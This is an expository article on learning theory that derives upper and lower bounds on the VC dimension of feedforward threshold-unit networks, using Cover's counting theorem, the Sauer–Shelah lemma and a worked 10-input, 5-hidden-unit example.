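# VC-dimension bounds for networks of threshold units and what they imply for generalisation

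## Threshold networks, training error and the VC dimension

A threshold unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In a network of threshold units, some units take the outputs of others as their inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of such a network is the size of the largest set of inputs that the network can label in every possible way as its weights vary. It limits how far the network's error rate on its training examples can differ from its error rate on new ones. This limit holds for every training algorithm and every source of data, provided that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Because the limit is so general, it is often too weak to be useful for large networks.

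### Units, networks and how to count them

A threshold unit with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, weights w₁, …, wₙ and threshold θ outputs

1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The equation w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = θ describes a hyperplane (a line when n = 2), and the unit outputs 1 on one side of it and 0 on the other. Some authors use −1 in place of 0. This does not change what a network can compute, because halving the weights in the next layer and shifting its thresholds compensates for the difference.

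A threshold unit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both given weight 1, computes logical AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. No single unit can compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, but a network of three units can. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and the output unit gives them weights 1 and −1 and has threshold 1.

Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *The VC-Dimension of Linear Threshold Networks*, describe a feedforward network as a set of input units, a set of computation units, and directed connections that form no loops. One can therefore number the units so that every connection runs from a lower number to a higher one, and compute the outputs in that order. The units and connections together are called the architecture. Varying the weights and thresholds on a fixed architecture yields a class of functions, and the VC dimension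 is a property of that class rather than of a single trained network.

An architecture has n inputs, N computation units (the hidden units and the output unit), W weights (including one threshold per unit) and L layers of computation units. The running example has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units each connected to all 10 inputs, and 1 output unit connected to all 5 hidden units. It has 50 + 5 = 55 connections and 6 thresholds, so n = 10, N = 6, W = 61 and L = 2.

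These are the conventions of Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, who set W equal to the number of connections plus the number of computation units. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, also count thresholds, which they call biases, and define L as the length of the longest path through the graph. However, their output unit is a plain weighted sum, and they take its sign afterwards. Other authors leave out thresholds, fix them all at one value, or count only hidden units, so "55 weights and 5 units" may describe the same network.

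### Why training error misleads

A training algorithm receives m examples, each an input with its correct label, and searches for weights that make the network label most of them correctly. The training error is the fraction of these examples that the network mislabels. We want to know the risk, which is the probability that the network misclassifies a new example from the same distribution.

Training error is a biased estimate of risk, because the algorithm picked the network for its low training error. Suppose the labels of 20 examples are fair coin tosses, so that every function has risk 1/2. A function chosen before seeing the labels gets all 20 right about once in a million trials. But if the architecture can produce every labelling of those 20 inputs, some choice of weights always fits the labels perfectly, and the resulting network still has risk 1/2. The running network can produce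 every labelling of any 20 inputs in general position (no 11 on a common hyperplane), by a construction Baum published in 1988.

A guarantee therefore has to hold simultaneously for every function the architecture can compute, so that it holds for the one training selects, whatever the selection procedure. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also attributes the difficulty to using one sample both to fit the classifier and to estimate its error.

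For a finite class of functions, two standard tools suffice. Take a function h and fix it before drawing any data. Whether h errs on an example is a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability equal to the risk of h, and the training error is the average of m independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average strays from its mean:

P(|training error − risk| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

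With ε = 0.1, 185 examples bring the right-hand side below 0.05.

Now let the class H contain |H| functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the chance that any function in H has a gap above ε is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

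|training error − risk| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of functions merely doubles one term.

When the selected function makes no training errors, a shorter argument gives a tighter bound. A function with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). By the union bound again, with probability at least 1 − δ every function with zero training error has risk at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m. This bound shrinks like 1/m rather than 1/√m. A function with zero training error is certain to exist in the realisable case, where some function in the class has zero risk. The agnostic case does not make that assumption.

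Neither bound applies as it stands to a network with real-valued weights, because the class is infinite, which makes ln|H| infinite and the guarantee empty. One way round this is to use the fact that computers store numbers in finitely many bits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the discretization trick. With 64 bits for each of its 61 weights, the network in the running example can compute at most 2^3904 functions, and the formula gives a sample size of 135,487 to keep every gap below 0.1 with probability 0.95. With 8 bits per weight, the sample size is 17,098. This works as a rough guide, but the answer depends on the number format. The count also includes the same function more than once, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold of a unit by the same positive number leaves its function unchanged.

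### Counting labellings instead of functions

Two functions that agree on the m training inputs have the same training error, whatever the labels are. Even an infinite class of binary-valued functions can produce at most 2^m labellings of those inputs, and often produces far fewer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, begin with the rays on a line, the functions that output 1 exactly when x ≤ a. There is one such function for each real number a, but moving a past m distinct points changes the labelling only m times, so the class produces only m + 1 labellings.

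This suggests the following definitions, for any class of functions with two output values.

- A dichotomy of a set of points is one assignment of the two labels to them.
- The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of dichotomies that the class can produce on any m points.
- The class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m dichotomies of that set.
- The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

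To prove that d is at least m, it is enough to find one set of m points that the class shatters, and the points can be placed wherever is convenient. Proving that d is less than m requires showing that the class shatters no set of m points.

If a class shatters a set of 2m points, it contains a function for every labelling of them, so the labels of any m points carry no information about the labels of the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that, for any learning algorithm that uses m examples, there is a distribution on those 2m points for which some function in the class labels every point correctly, but the algorithm has probability at least 1/7 of returning a function with risk 1/8 or more. A class with infinite VC dimension therefore admits no guarantee that holds for all distributions. When the VC dimension d is finite, such a guarantee exists, with the growth function replacing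 |H|, though its proof must also deal with inputs outside the sample.

### Half-planes

A threshold unit with two inputs labels the points of the plane by means of a line. Its VC dimension is 3.

Three points that do not lie on one line have eight dichotomies. Two of these give every point the same label, and a line that passes outside the triangle produces them. The other six separate one corner from the other two, which a line can always do. The class therefore shatters the three points. It cannot shatter three points on one line, because no half-plane contains the outer two and misses the middle one, but the definition requires only one shattered set of three points.

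Half-planes cannot produce every dichotomy of four points. Suppose first that one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. If that point is labelled 0 and the others 1, no half-plane gives this labelling, because any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. If the ends of one diagonal are labelled 1 and the ends of the other 0, the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the dividing line. On the corners of a square this labelling is exclusive or, so a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive or. When no three of the four points lie on a line, half-planes produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies, missing only the labelling described for that arrangement and its reverse.

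The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. The lower bound uses the origin and the n points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Setting θ to −1/2 gives the origin label 1, and setting it to 1/2 gives label 0. Setting wᵢ to 1 or −1 then gives the i-th of the other points label 1 or 0, respectively. The unit can therefore realise every dichotomy of these n + 1 points.

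For the upper bound, take any n + 2 points. Requiring a weighted sum of the points to be zero and the coefficients to add up to zero gives n + 1 linear equations in n + 2 unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. Let A be the points with positive coefficients and B those with negative coefficients. After rescaling, as lecture notes from the University of Washington show, a weighted average of the points in A equals a weighted average of the points in B. If a unit gave label 1 to all of A and 0 to all of B, its weighted sum at this common point would be both at least θ and below θ. Threshold units therefore cannot shatter any n + 2 points, and d = n + 1.

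The VC dimension of a threshold unit depends on the convention for its threshold. *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) gives n + 1 for units with inputs of 0 and 1 and a free threshold. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, fix the threshold at 1 and get n. The results are consistent because fixing the threshold at 1 always gives the origin the label 0, so no shattered set can contain it.

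In both versions d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this equality does not hold in general. The functions that output the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter a, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because the wave can oscillate fast enough when a is large to match any labels on suitably chosen points.

The number of functions in a class limits its VC dimension but does not determine it. A finite class H needs at least 2^d members to shatter d points, so d ≤ log₂|H|. There are 2^Θ(n²) different threshold functions on n binary inputs, which makes this bound of order n², but their VC dimension is only n. Doron-Arad and colleagues also found a related class whose VC dimension does reach order n². They let one threshold unit read the latest n bits of a sequence, append its output as the next bit, and repeat. After n² or more steps, the class of functions from the starting bits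 to the final bit has VC dimension of order n², although it has no more members than the original class of threshold functions.

In the running example, each hidden unit has VC dimension 11 and the output unit has VC dimension 6, for a total of 5 × 11 + 6 = 61, which equals W. The network as a whole is harder to analyse because its output depends on the hidden units in combination. For some architectures, the VC dimension of the network exceeds the number of weights.

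### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

Up to m = d the growth function is exactly 2^m. Beyond d it could in principle fall just short of 2^m, by a single dichotomy, and then ln Π(m) would grow in proportion to m and a bound built on it would never improve with more data. The Sauer–Shelah lemma excludes this. For a class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 and any m ≥ d,

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m, and e ≈ 2.718. Once m passes d, exponential growth gives way to polynomial growth. Half-planes, with d = 3, can produce at most 166,751 dichotomies of 100 points, out of roughly 1.27 × 10^30. In logarithms, ln Π(m) is at most d ln(em/d), a finite stand-in for the infinite ln|H|.

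The proof uses the fact that a collection of dichotomies of a finite set shatters at least as many subsets of that set as the collection has dichotomies, where the empty set counts as shattered by any non-empty collection. Since no shattered subset has more than d points, the number of dichotomies is at most the number of subsets with at most d points, which is the sum above.

To prove the statement by induction, we delete one point x. Each dichotomy of the remaining points then comes from either one dichotomy in the original collection or two that differ at x. The size of the original collection is therefore the number of distinct dichotomies on the remaining points plus the number that arise twice. By induction, the distinct dichotomies shatter at least as many subsets as there are distinct dichotomies, and none of these subsets contains x. The dichotomies that arise twice also shatter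 at least as many subsets as there are such dichotomies. Each of them extends to x with either label, so the original collection shatters each of those subsets with x added. Since these enlarged subsets all contain x, none has already been counted, and the original collection shatters at least as many subsets as it has dichotomies.

The University of Washington notes use the five dichotomies 011, 110, 101, 100 and 111 of three points as an example. Deleting the first point leaves four distinct dichotomies, 11, 10, 01 and 00, of which only 11 arises twice. Together, these four shatter the empty set, each remaining point alone, and the pair. The dichotomy 11, taken alone, shatters only the empty set, and adding the first point to that set gives a fifth shattered subset. The number of shattered subsets therefore equals the number of dichotomies.

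The second inequality in the lemma follows from the binomial theorem. Because m/d is at least 1, multiplying each term C(m,i) by (m/d)^(d−i) does not decrease it. By the binomial theorem, the resulting sum is at most (m/d)^d (1 + d/m)^m, which is at most (em/d)^d because (1 + d/m)^m is at most e^d.

### Where the ideas came from

Engineers studied threshold units before learning theorists did. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the dichotomies that a single unit can produce and concluded that it can typically separate about two random patterns per adjustable weight. He also found that when labels are assigned at random, it takes a large number of training examples to determine the label of a new pattern. In Moscow, Vapnik and Chervonenkis had drafted their results on uniform convergence by July 1966, announced them in 1968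 and published the proofs in 1971. Their version of the lemma relating the growth function to the VC dimension d gives a bound of m^(d+1) + 1, one power of m more than necessary. Sauer, who had the question from Paul Erdős, and Shelah each published the lemma in 1972, and Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, notes that Sauer's bound is optimal. Baum and Haussler combined the two lines of work in 1989, when they bounded the growth function of a whole feedforward network by the product of its units' growth functions.

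## Bounding the VC dimension from above

A class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets, so a network whose growth function Π(m) is below 2^m has VC dimension less than m. We can therefore bound the VC dimension from above by bounding Π(m) and finding an m at which that bound is below 2^m. A single threshold unit has an exact formula for Π(m), and a network's growth function is at most the product of its units' growth functions.

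### Counting the dichotomies of one unit

To turn the threshold θ into a weight, we give every input point an extra coordinate equal to 1 and set the unit's weight on that coordinate to −θ. The unit now outputs 1 when w·x ≥ 0, where w and x have r = n + 1 coordinates, and its dividing hyperplane passes through the origin. If some of a finite set of points lie on the hyperplane, lowering θ slightly moves it off them without changing any label, so we can assume that w·x is nonzero at every point in the set.

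A set of vectors in r dimensions is in general position if any r or fewer of them are linearly independent. For more than n of the original points in n dimensions, this means that no n + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. Let R(m, r) be the number of dichotomies of m such vectors that hyperplanes through the origin can produce. The function-counting theorem, which Cover proved in his 1964 report, gives the same number for every set in general position:

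R(m, r) = 2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, r−1)],

where C(a, b) is 0 if b is greater than a.

The proof is by induction on m, and Orhan (2014) gives a short version in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Given m vectors, we add a new vector v and count the ways each dichotomy of the old vectors extends to v.

Suppose first that some w produces the old dichotomy and satisfies w·v = 0. Adding a small multiple of v to w makes w·v positive, and subtracting it makes w·v negative. If the multiple is small enough, none of the old labels change, so the old dichotomy extends in two ways.

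Now suppose that no such w exists. If w₁ and w₂ both produced the old dichotomy, but w₁ gave v the label 1 and w₂ gave it the label 0, some weighted average of w₁ and w₂ would have inner product zero with v. That average would still produce the old dichotomy, because w₁·x and w₂·x have the same sign for every old vector x. This contradicts the assumption, so the old dichotomy extends in only one way.

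R(m+1, r) is therefore R(m, r) plus the number of old dichotomies that some w perpendicular to v can produce. For such a w, projecting x onto the (r−1)-dimensional space perpendicular to v leaves w·x unchanged, so we can count dichotomies of the projected vectors instead. The projections are again in general position: if r − 1 or fewer of them were linearly dependent, the vectors they came from would, together with v, form a dependent set of at most r vectors. Hence

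R(m+1, r) = R(m, r) + R(m, r−1).

A single nonzero vector has two dichotomies, so R(1, r) = 2 for every r ≥ 1, and R(m, 0) = 0. The formula agrees with both starting values. Pascal's rule, C(m−1, i) + C(m−1, i−1) = C(m, i), then carries it from m to m + 1. Setting r = n + 1 gives the count for a unit with n inputs and an adjustable threshold:

2 [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)].

In the plane, where n = 2, this gives 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and 32 dichotomies for one to six points. The recurrence gives the count for four points from the count for three. Lines produce all 8 dichotomies of three points, and lines through the fourth point produce R(3, 2) = 6 of these. Those 6 each extend to four points in two ways and the other 2 in one way, for a total of 14.

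The count is much older than threshold units. Each vector x defines a hyperplane w·x = 0 in the space of weights, and weight vectors in the same region between these hyperplanes produce the same labels. So m hyperplanes through the origin, in general position, divide r-dimensional space into R(m, r) regions. Cover and Efron trace this result to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

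### The growth function and VC dimension of one unit

The growth function is a maximum over all sets of m points, including those not in general position, but these cannot have more dichotomies than sets in general position. We can shift any dividing hyperplane so that no point lies on it, and moving the points slightly then does not change their labels. We can therefore move any finite set into general position without losing a dichotomy, so Cover's count is exactly the growth function of a threshold unit.

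*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of dichotomies of sets that are not in general position. It measures how degenerate a set is by the dimension r of the space its vectors span and the largest s such that any s of the vectors are linearly independent. If s = r, the number of dichotomies is R(m, s). If s is positive but smaller than r, the number lies strictly between R(m, s) and R(m, r). For example, four points in the plane with exactly three of them on a line have s = 2 and r = 3, so the number must lie between 8 and 14. It is 12, because the three points on the line have 6 dichotomies and the fourth point can take either label in each case.

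The formula confirms that the VC dimension is d = n + 1. For m ≤ n + 1, the sum contains every binomial coefficient C(m−1, i), so it equals 2^(m−1) and the unit produces all 2^m dichotomies. For m = n + 2 points in general position, the sum lacks only C(n+1, n+1) = 1, so the unit produces all but two of the 2^m dichotomies, whatever n is. In the plane, for example, it produces 14 of the 16 dichotomies of four points.

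When m = 2(n + 1), the sum contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients C(m−1, i), and by symmetry it equals half of their total. The unit then produces exactly half of all dichotomies, for example 32 of 64 for six points in the plane. Cover's capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight comes from this result. Häberle and Bölcskei distinguish the VC dimension, which requires only one favourable set, from the capacity, which applies to almost all sets. A hidden unit in the running network has capacity 22, twice its VC dimension.

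For large m, Cover's count is much smaller than the Sauer–Shelah bound. For 100 points in the plane, Cover's count is 9,902 dichotomies, while the lemma gives 166,751. The lemma uses only the fact that d = n + 1 and gives a polynomial in m of degree n + 1, while the true count has degree n. This difference matters more in a network with several units, because the counts for the individual units are multiplied together.

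### From one unit to a network

For a network with N computation units, the product bound of Baum and Haussler is

Π(m) ≤ Π₁(m) × Π₂(m) × … × Π_N(m),

where Πᵢ is the growth function of unit i.

To prove it, we fix any m input points and consider the units in the order in which the network computes their outputs. The first unit receives only coordinates of these points, so it can label them in at most Π₁(m) ways, even though its weights can take infinitely many values. Weights that give the same labels are interchangeable, because the unit passes only its labels to the rest of the network.

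Once we fix one of these labellings, the second unit's input at each of the m points is also fixed, since it consists of coordinates of the point and possibly the first unit's label. The second unit can therefore label the points in at most Π₂(m) ways, even if some of these inputs coincide. Together, the first two units have at most Π₁(m) × Π₂(m) labellings. We continue in this way up to the output unit, whose labels are the network's own.

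The three-unit network for exclusive or is small enough to work out by hand. Each hidden unit produces at most m² − m + 2 dichotomies of m points, which is Cover's count for n = 2. The output unit receives two binary values, and threshold units can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs. Hence

Π(m) ≤ 14 (m² − m + 2)².

At m = 21 the right-hand side is about 2.49 million, which is more than 2^21 (about 2.10 million). At m = 22 it is about 3.01 million, which is less than 2^22 (about 4.19 million), so the VC dimension of this architecture is at most 21. The product overestimates the number of dichotomies, especially for small m, because different combinations of hidden labels often lead to the same output labels. At m = 4 it gives 2,744, although four points have only 16 dichotomies.

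To obtain a formula for any architecture, we apply the Sauer–Shelah lemma to each unit. Let dᵢ be the VC dimension of unit i, which equals its number of weights, so that these numbers add up to W. For m ≥ W, every dᵢ is at most m, so the lemma applies to every unit and gives

Π(m) ≤ (em/d₁)^d₁ × (em/d₂)^d₂ × … × (em/d_N)^d_N.

This bound still depends on how the weights are divided among the units. To remove that dependence, take logarithms and divide by W. The result is a weighted average of the numbers log(em/dᵢ), with weights dᵢ/W that add up to 1. Because the logarithm is concave, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of the numbers em/dᵢ with these weights is

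(d₁/W)(em/d₁) + … + (d_N/W)(em/d_N) = Nem/W,

since each of the N terms equals em/W. Multiplying by W again and undoing the logarithm gives

Π(m) ≤ (Nem/W)^W for m ≥ W.

The two bounds are equal when all units have the same number of inputs. Baum and Haussler express the same step in terms of entropy, using the fact that N positive fractions that add up to 1 have an entropy of at most log N.

Zhao argues similarly, with one rule for units in the same layer and another for successive layers, but then drops the denominators dᵢ to get (em)^W. This is simpler and still gives a VC-dimension bound of order W log W, but the constants are worse. For the running network, Zhao's upper bound is 659, compared with 414 when we keep N/W inside the bracket.

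### Solving for the VC dimension

If the network shatters m ≥ W points, then 2^m ≤ (Nem/W)^W. The unknown m appears on both sides, so Baum and Haussler try the value m = 2W log(eN). Taking W-th roots, the left-hand side becomes (eN)² and the right-hand side becomes 2eN log(eN). The inequality therefore fails if

eN > 2 log(eN).

For N = 2 this reads 5.44 > 4.89, and as N increases the left-hand side grows faster than the right. The inequality also continues to fail for larger m, because each additional point doubles 2^m but multiplies (Nem/W)^W by less than 2 once m is above about 1.44W. Hence, for N ≥ 2,

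d ≤ 2W log(eN).

The proof needs at least two units, because for N = 1 the condition would be 2.72 > 2.89, which is false. A single unit does not need this bound, since its VC dimension is exactly W.

The logarithm enters because the growth bound is a power of m. Writing m = cW turns the inequality into 2^c ≤ eNc, which no longer contains W. The bound is therefore W times a factor that depends only on the number of units and grows roughly like log N. For six units the largest possible c is about 6.8, and for 1,000 units it is about 15.3. The closed formula gives 8.1 and 22.8 because Baum and Haussler substitute a convenient value instead of the exact solution.

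Maass (1994) attributes the first upper bound of order W log W to work by Cover from 1964. That bound is not in Cover's report of February 1964, which only announced a later study of networks. In *Notes on Classification Capacities*, Cover (1965) found capacities for single units and some small networks, and discussed bounds for general networks. Whether the logarithm is necessary remained open until Maass's paper.

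### The running network

The running network has N = 6 and W = 61. In the closed formula, eN is about 16.31 and its base-2 logarithm is about 4.028. Multiplying by 2W = 122 gives 491.4, so the VC dimension is at most 491.

Solving the inequality numerically lowers the upper bound on the VC dimension to 414. At m = 414 the growth bound (Nem/W)^W is about 2^414.2, just enough to allow a shattered set. At m = 415 it is about 2^414.4, less than the 2^415 needed. The reduction of 77 comes entirely from solving the inequality more accurately.

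The averaging step raises the limit only slightly here because the 61 weights are divided almost evenly, with 11 for each hidden unit and 6 for the output unit. Using the Sauer–Shelah bound for each unit separately lowers the limit from 414 to 412.

Cover's count makes a larger difference. Around m = 330, the Sauer–Shelah bound gives at most about 2^69.8 dichotomies for each hidden unit, while the exact number is about 2^62.6. Using Cover's count for all six units lowers the limit to 355.

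We can tighten the count for the output unit further. It receives five binary values, so it distinguishes at most 2^5 = 32 cases, however many points enter the network. Once the hidden units' labels are fixed, each threshold function of five binary inputs gives one labelling of the m points. For every m, the output unit therefore contributes at most as many labellings as there are such functions.

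Applying Cover's count to all 32 binary inputs gives at most 412,736 functions, and an upper bound of 332 for the network. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) describes this count as the classical upper bound, which several authors obtained in the early 1960s. The true number of functions is smaller because the 32 inputs are the corners of a cube and far from general position. OEIS's *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* lists the exact values, including 14 for two inputs and 94,572 for five.

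The output unit has 94,572 functions, or about 2^16.53. At m = 329, each hidden unit has about 2^62.63 dichotomies, so the five together have about 2^313.15 combinations. Multiplying by the number of output functions gives about 2^329.68, which is more than 2^329. At m = 330 the total is about 2^329.90, which is less than 2^330, so the VC dimension of the running network is at most 329.

| Method | Upper bound on d |
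|---|---|
| Closed formula, 2W log(eN) | 491 |
| Numerical solution of 2^m ≤ (Nem/W)^W | 414 |
| Sauer–Shelah bound for each unit separately | 412 |
| Cover's count for every unit | 355 |
| Cover's count for hidden units, at most 412,736 output functions | 332 |
| Cover's count for hidden units, exactly 94,572 output functions | 329 |

Xie also proves that the number of threshold functions of n binary inputs is asymptotically 2C(2^n − 1, n), with a relative error that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The classical bound therefore overestimates the number only slightly when n is large. For five inputs, however, the formula gives 339,822, about 3.6 times the true number, so the running example needs the enumerated value.

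The product behind the limit of 329 still counts most labellings many times over. Permuting the five hidden units in any of 120 ways leaves the output unchanged if the output unit's weights move with them. So does reversing the labels of any of the hidden units, in any of 32 ways, if the output unit's weights and threshold compensate. The product counts these 120 × 32 = 3,840 variants separately. Counting them once would lower the limit by only about 15, to 314, because dividing the count by 3,840 subtracts about 12 from its logarithm. Any much larger improvement would have to come from less obvious cases in which quite different hidden labels lead to the same output.

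### A later bound for piecewise-constant units

Bartlett and colleagues derive a bound for networks whose hidden units apply a piecewise polynomial function to their weighted sums. A threshold unit is the simplest case, with two constant pieces. For threshold units their theorem gives, when N > 2,

d ≤ L + W log(4eN log(2eN)).

For the running network this is 2 + 61 × 8.358, or about 511.8. The bound of 511 is valid but slightly weaker than the 491 from Baum and Haussler's formula.

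Their proof counts regions in the space of weights, as in the geometric form of Cover's theorem, but for the whole network at once. It fixes m input points and divides the W-dimensional weight space into regions, one layer at a time, so that the labels each processed unit gives the m points are constant within a region. A layer with u units and v weights multiplies the number of regions by at most 2(2emu/v)^v, whereas the Sauer–Shelah bound gives (emu/v)^v for a layer of identical units. The extra factors of 2, one per layer and one per weight, come from a lemma that also covers polynomials of higher degree. In the running network they multiply the count by 2^63, and solving the resulting inequality numerically gives a bound of 490, compared with 412 from the unit-by-unit count.

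The newer formula comes from a more accurate solution of the inequality. Its leading term is W log N, half the 2W log N in Baum and Haussler's closed formula. For ordinary layered networks, the newer formula gives the smaller bound once there are about nine units. With 1,000 units, it allows about 17.0 points per weight, not counting the added L, compared with 22.8 for Baum and Haussler's.

One can also apply the later solution method to the earlier count. The lemma that Bartlett and colleagues use to solve their inequality applies to (Nem/W)^W whenever eN is at least 16, that is, from six units upwards. This gives

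d ≤ W log(2eN log(eN)),

which is 429 for the running network and about 15.9 points per weight for 1,000 units. For threshold networks of this size, the combined formula is better than either of the published ones and almost as good as a numerical solution.

### Mistakes in applying the bounds

If W leaves out the thresholds, it is 55 for the running network, and the closed formula gives 443 instead of 491. This omission would be correct if all the thresholds were fixed, since a unit with j inputs and a fixed threshold has VC dimension at most j. The proof does not support the smaller number when the thresholds are adjustable. In this example 443 is still a true bound, because the more careful count gives 329. For a single unit with n inputs, however, the same omission gives n, which is too small because the VC dimension is n + 1.

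For the running network, the bound 2W log₂(eN) is 491. Replacing N with W inside the logarithm gives 899, which is still a valid bound but nearly twice as large. Replacing W with N in front of the logarithm gives 2N log₂(eN), or 48, which cannot be a bound in general because it does not depend on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, one hidden unit can already shatter 1,001 points, and the output unit can pass its labels on unchanged, so the network can shatter them too. Leaving the output unit out of N would give 459, and using a natural logarithm instead of base 2 would give 340.

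The growth bound (Nem/W)^W requires m ≥ W, because the Sauer–Shelah bound (em/d)^d can be too small when m is less than d. For three points, the formula bounds the number of dichotomies of the running network at about 0.0000014, although the network can produce all eight. When m is smaller than W, we can safely use 2^m, which no class can exceed, or the product of Cover's counts, which holds for every m. The condition is easy to overlook for a large network, which may have far more weights than there are training examples.

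## Checking the bound from below

The VC dimension of the running network is at most 329. To bound it from below, we need only find one set of points that the network shatters. One hidden unit already shatters 11 points, and the output unit can pass on that unit's labels, so the VC dimension is at least 11. Using all five hidden units raises the lower bound to 51.

### Cutting out slices

Baum's 1988 construction uses hidden units in pairs. Any n points in n-dimensional space lie on a common hyperplane. If a set is in general position, a hyperplane through n of its points misses all the others. Let this hyperplane be w·x = θ, and let ε be very small. Unit A outputs 1 when w·x ≥ θ − ε, and unit B outputs 1 when w·x ≥ θ + ε. The difference A − B is 1 in a thin slice around the hyperplane and 0 elsewhere.

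In any labelling of 2jn points in general position, one of the two labels occurs at most jn times. We divide the points with that label into j groups of at most n and cut out each group with its own slice. The output unit gives every A weight 1 and every B weight −1, and has threshold 1, so it outputs 1 at exactly these points. If their label is 0, we reverse the signs of the output weights and set the threshold to 0.

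Each pair of hidden units thus accounts for 2n points. Baum and Haussler conclude that a network with k hidden units has VC dimension at least 2⌊k/2⌋n. The network in our running example has two pairs and a spare unit, so it shatters any 40 points in general position. Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, trace the slicing technique to work by Nilsson in 1965.

Slicing does not work directly when the inputs are binary, because the corners of a cube are not in general position. In three dimensions, for example, the plane through three corners of a face also contains the fourth. Baum and Haussler avoid this problem by choosing corners at random. A random group of slightly fewer than n corners is very likely to span a space that contains no other corners except their negatives, so a slice can still isolate any part of the group. For large n, a network with k hidden units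 can therefore shatter most sets of about kn/2 corners. The proof uses groups of n(1 − 10/ln n) corners, which is positive only when n is above e^10, or about 22,000 inputs. For smaller n, Baum and Haussler use a result of Littlestone about logical formulas to get a lower bound of kn/4, provided k is not too large compared with 2^(n/2).

### Points along a curve

Slicing leaves the fifth hidden unit of the running network unused. In *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, Kowalczyk states the stronger result that k hidden units can produce every labelling of any kn + 1 points in general position. A lower bound on the VC dimension requires this for only one set of kn + 1 points, and Kowalczyk's analysis of points on a curve provides such a set.

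For the running network, we place 51 points along the curve x(t) = (t, t², …, t¹⁰). On this curve, w·x(t) − θ is a polynomial in t of degree at most 10. We can choose a hidden unit's weights and threshold to give this polynomial any ten roots, so the unit's output can change at any ten places along the curve.

A labelling of 51 points changes at most 50 times from one point to the next. Suppose the first point has label 0. We assign the first ten changes to one hidden unit, the next ten to another, and so on, and choose signs so that every unit starts at 0. After ten changes a unit is back at 0, so it outputs 1 only within its own stretch of the curve. The five outputs therefore sum to the correct label at every point, and an output unit with weights 1 and threshold 1 reproduces it. If there are fewer than 50 changes, we put the spare roots beyond the last point. If the first point has label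 1, we construct the opposite labelling and reverse the output unit.

When n is odd, a hidden unit that starts at 0 ends at 1. Alternating the signs of the output weights corrects for this, so d ≥ kn + 1 for every n and k. The three-unit network that computes exclusive or therefore has a VC dimension of at least 5, compared with the upper bound of 21.

The network in the running example cannot shatter 52 points on the curve. Alternating labels change 51 times along the curve, but the network's output can change only where a hidden unit changes, and the hidden units change at most 50 times in total. A better lower bound would need points in a different arrangement.

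A fully connected network with one hidden layer has W = kn + 2k + 1 weights, so kn + 1 is close to W when n is large. Bartlett (1993) proved in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks* that the VC dimension is at least proportional to W for arbitrary threshold networks with two layers and for some fully connected ones with three. According to Anthony and Bartlett, the three-layer result requires that the second layer not have too many units. Baum and Haussler had given an upper bound for networks with several hidden layers but had otherwise left that case largely open.

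These lower bounds also hold when the hidden units are sigmoids, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weighted sum increases. Anthony and Bartlett prove this by multiplying each unit's weights and threshold by a large constant, which makes the sigmoid as close to a step as necessary on any finite set of points. The upper bounds do not extend to sigmoid units in this way, because the counting argument fails when a unit has infinitely many output values.

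### Storing more than one label per weight

The lower bounds so far grow in proportion to W, while the upper bound has an extra factor of log N. In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) constructed networks whose VC dimension exceeds W. A single threshold unit has VC dimension equal to its number of weights, so W is also the sum of the VC dimensions of a network's units. Many researchers had expected a better proof to remove the logarithm, and Maass himself remarks that it is hard to imagine a network exceeding this sum.

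The VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters for much simpler classes too. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) studies balls in n-dimensional space, where the distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates. Each ball has n + 1 parameters, n for the centre and one for the radius, but the VC dimension of the class is at least roughly 5n/3.

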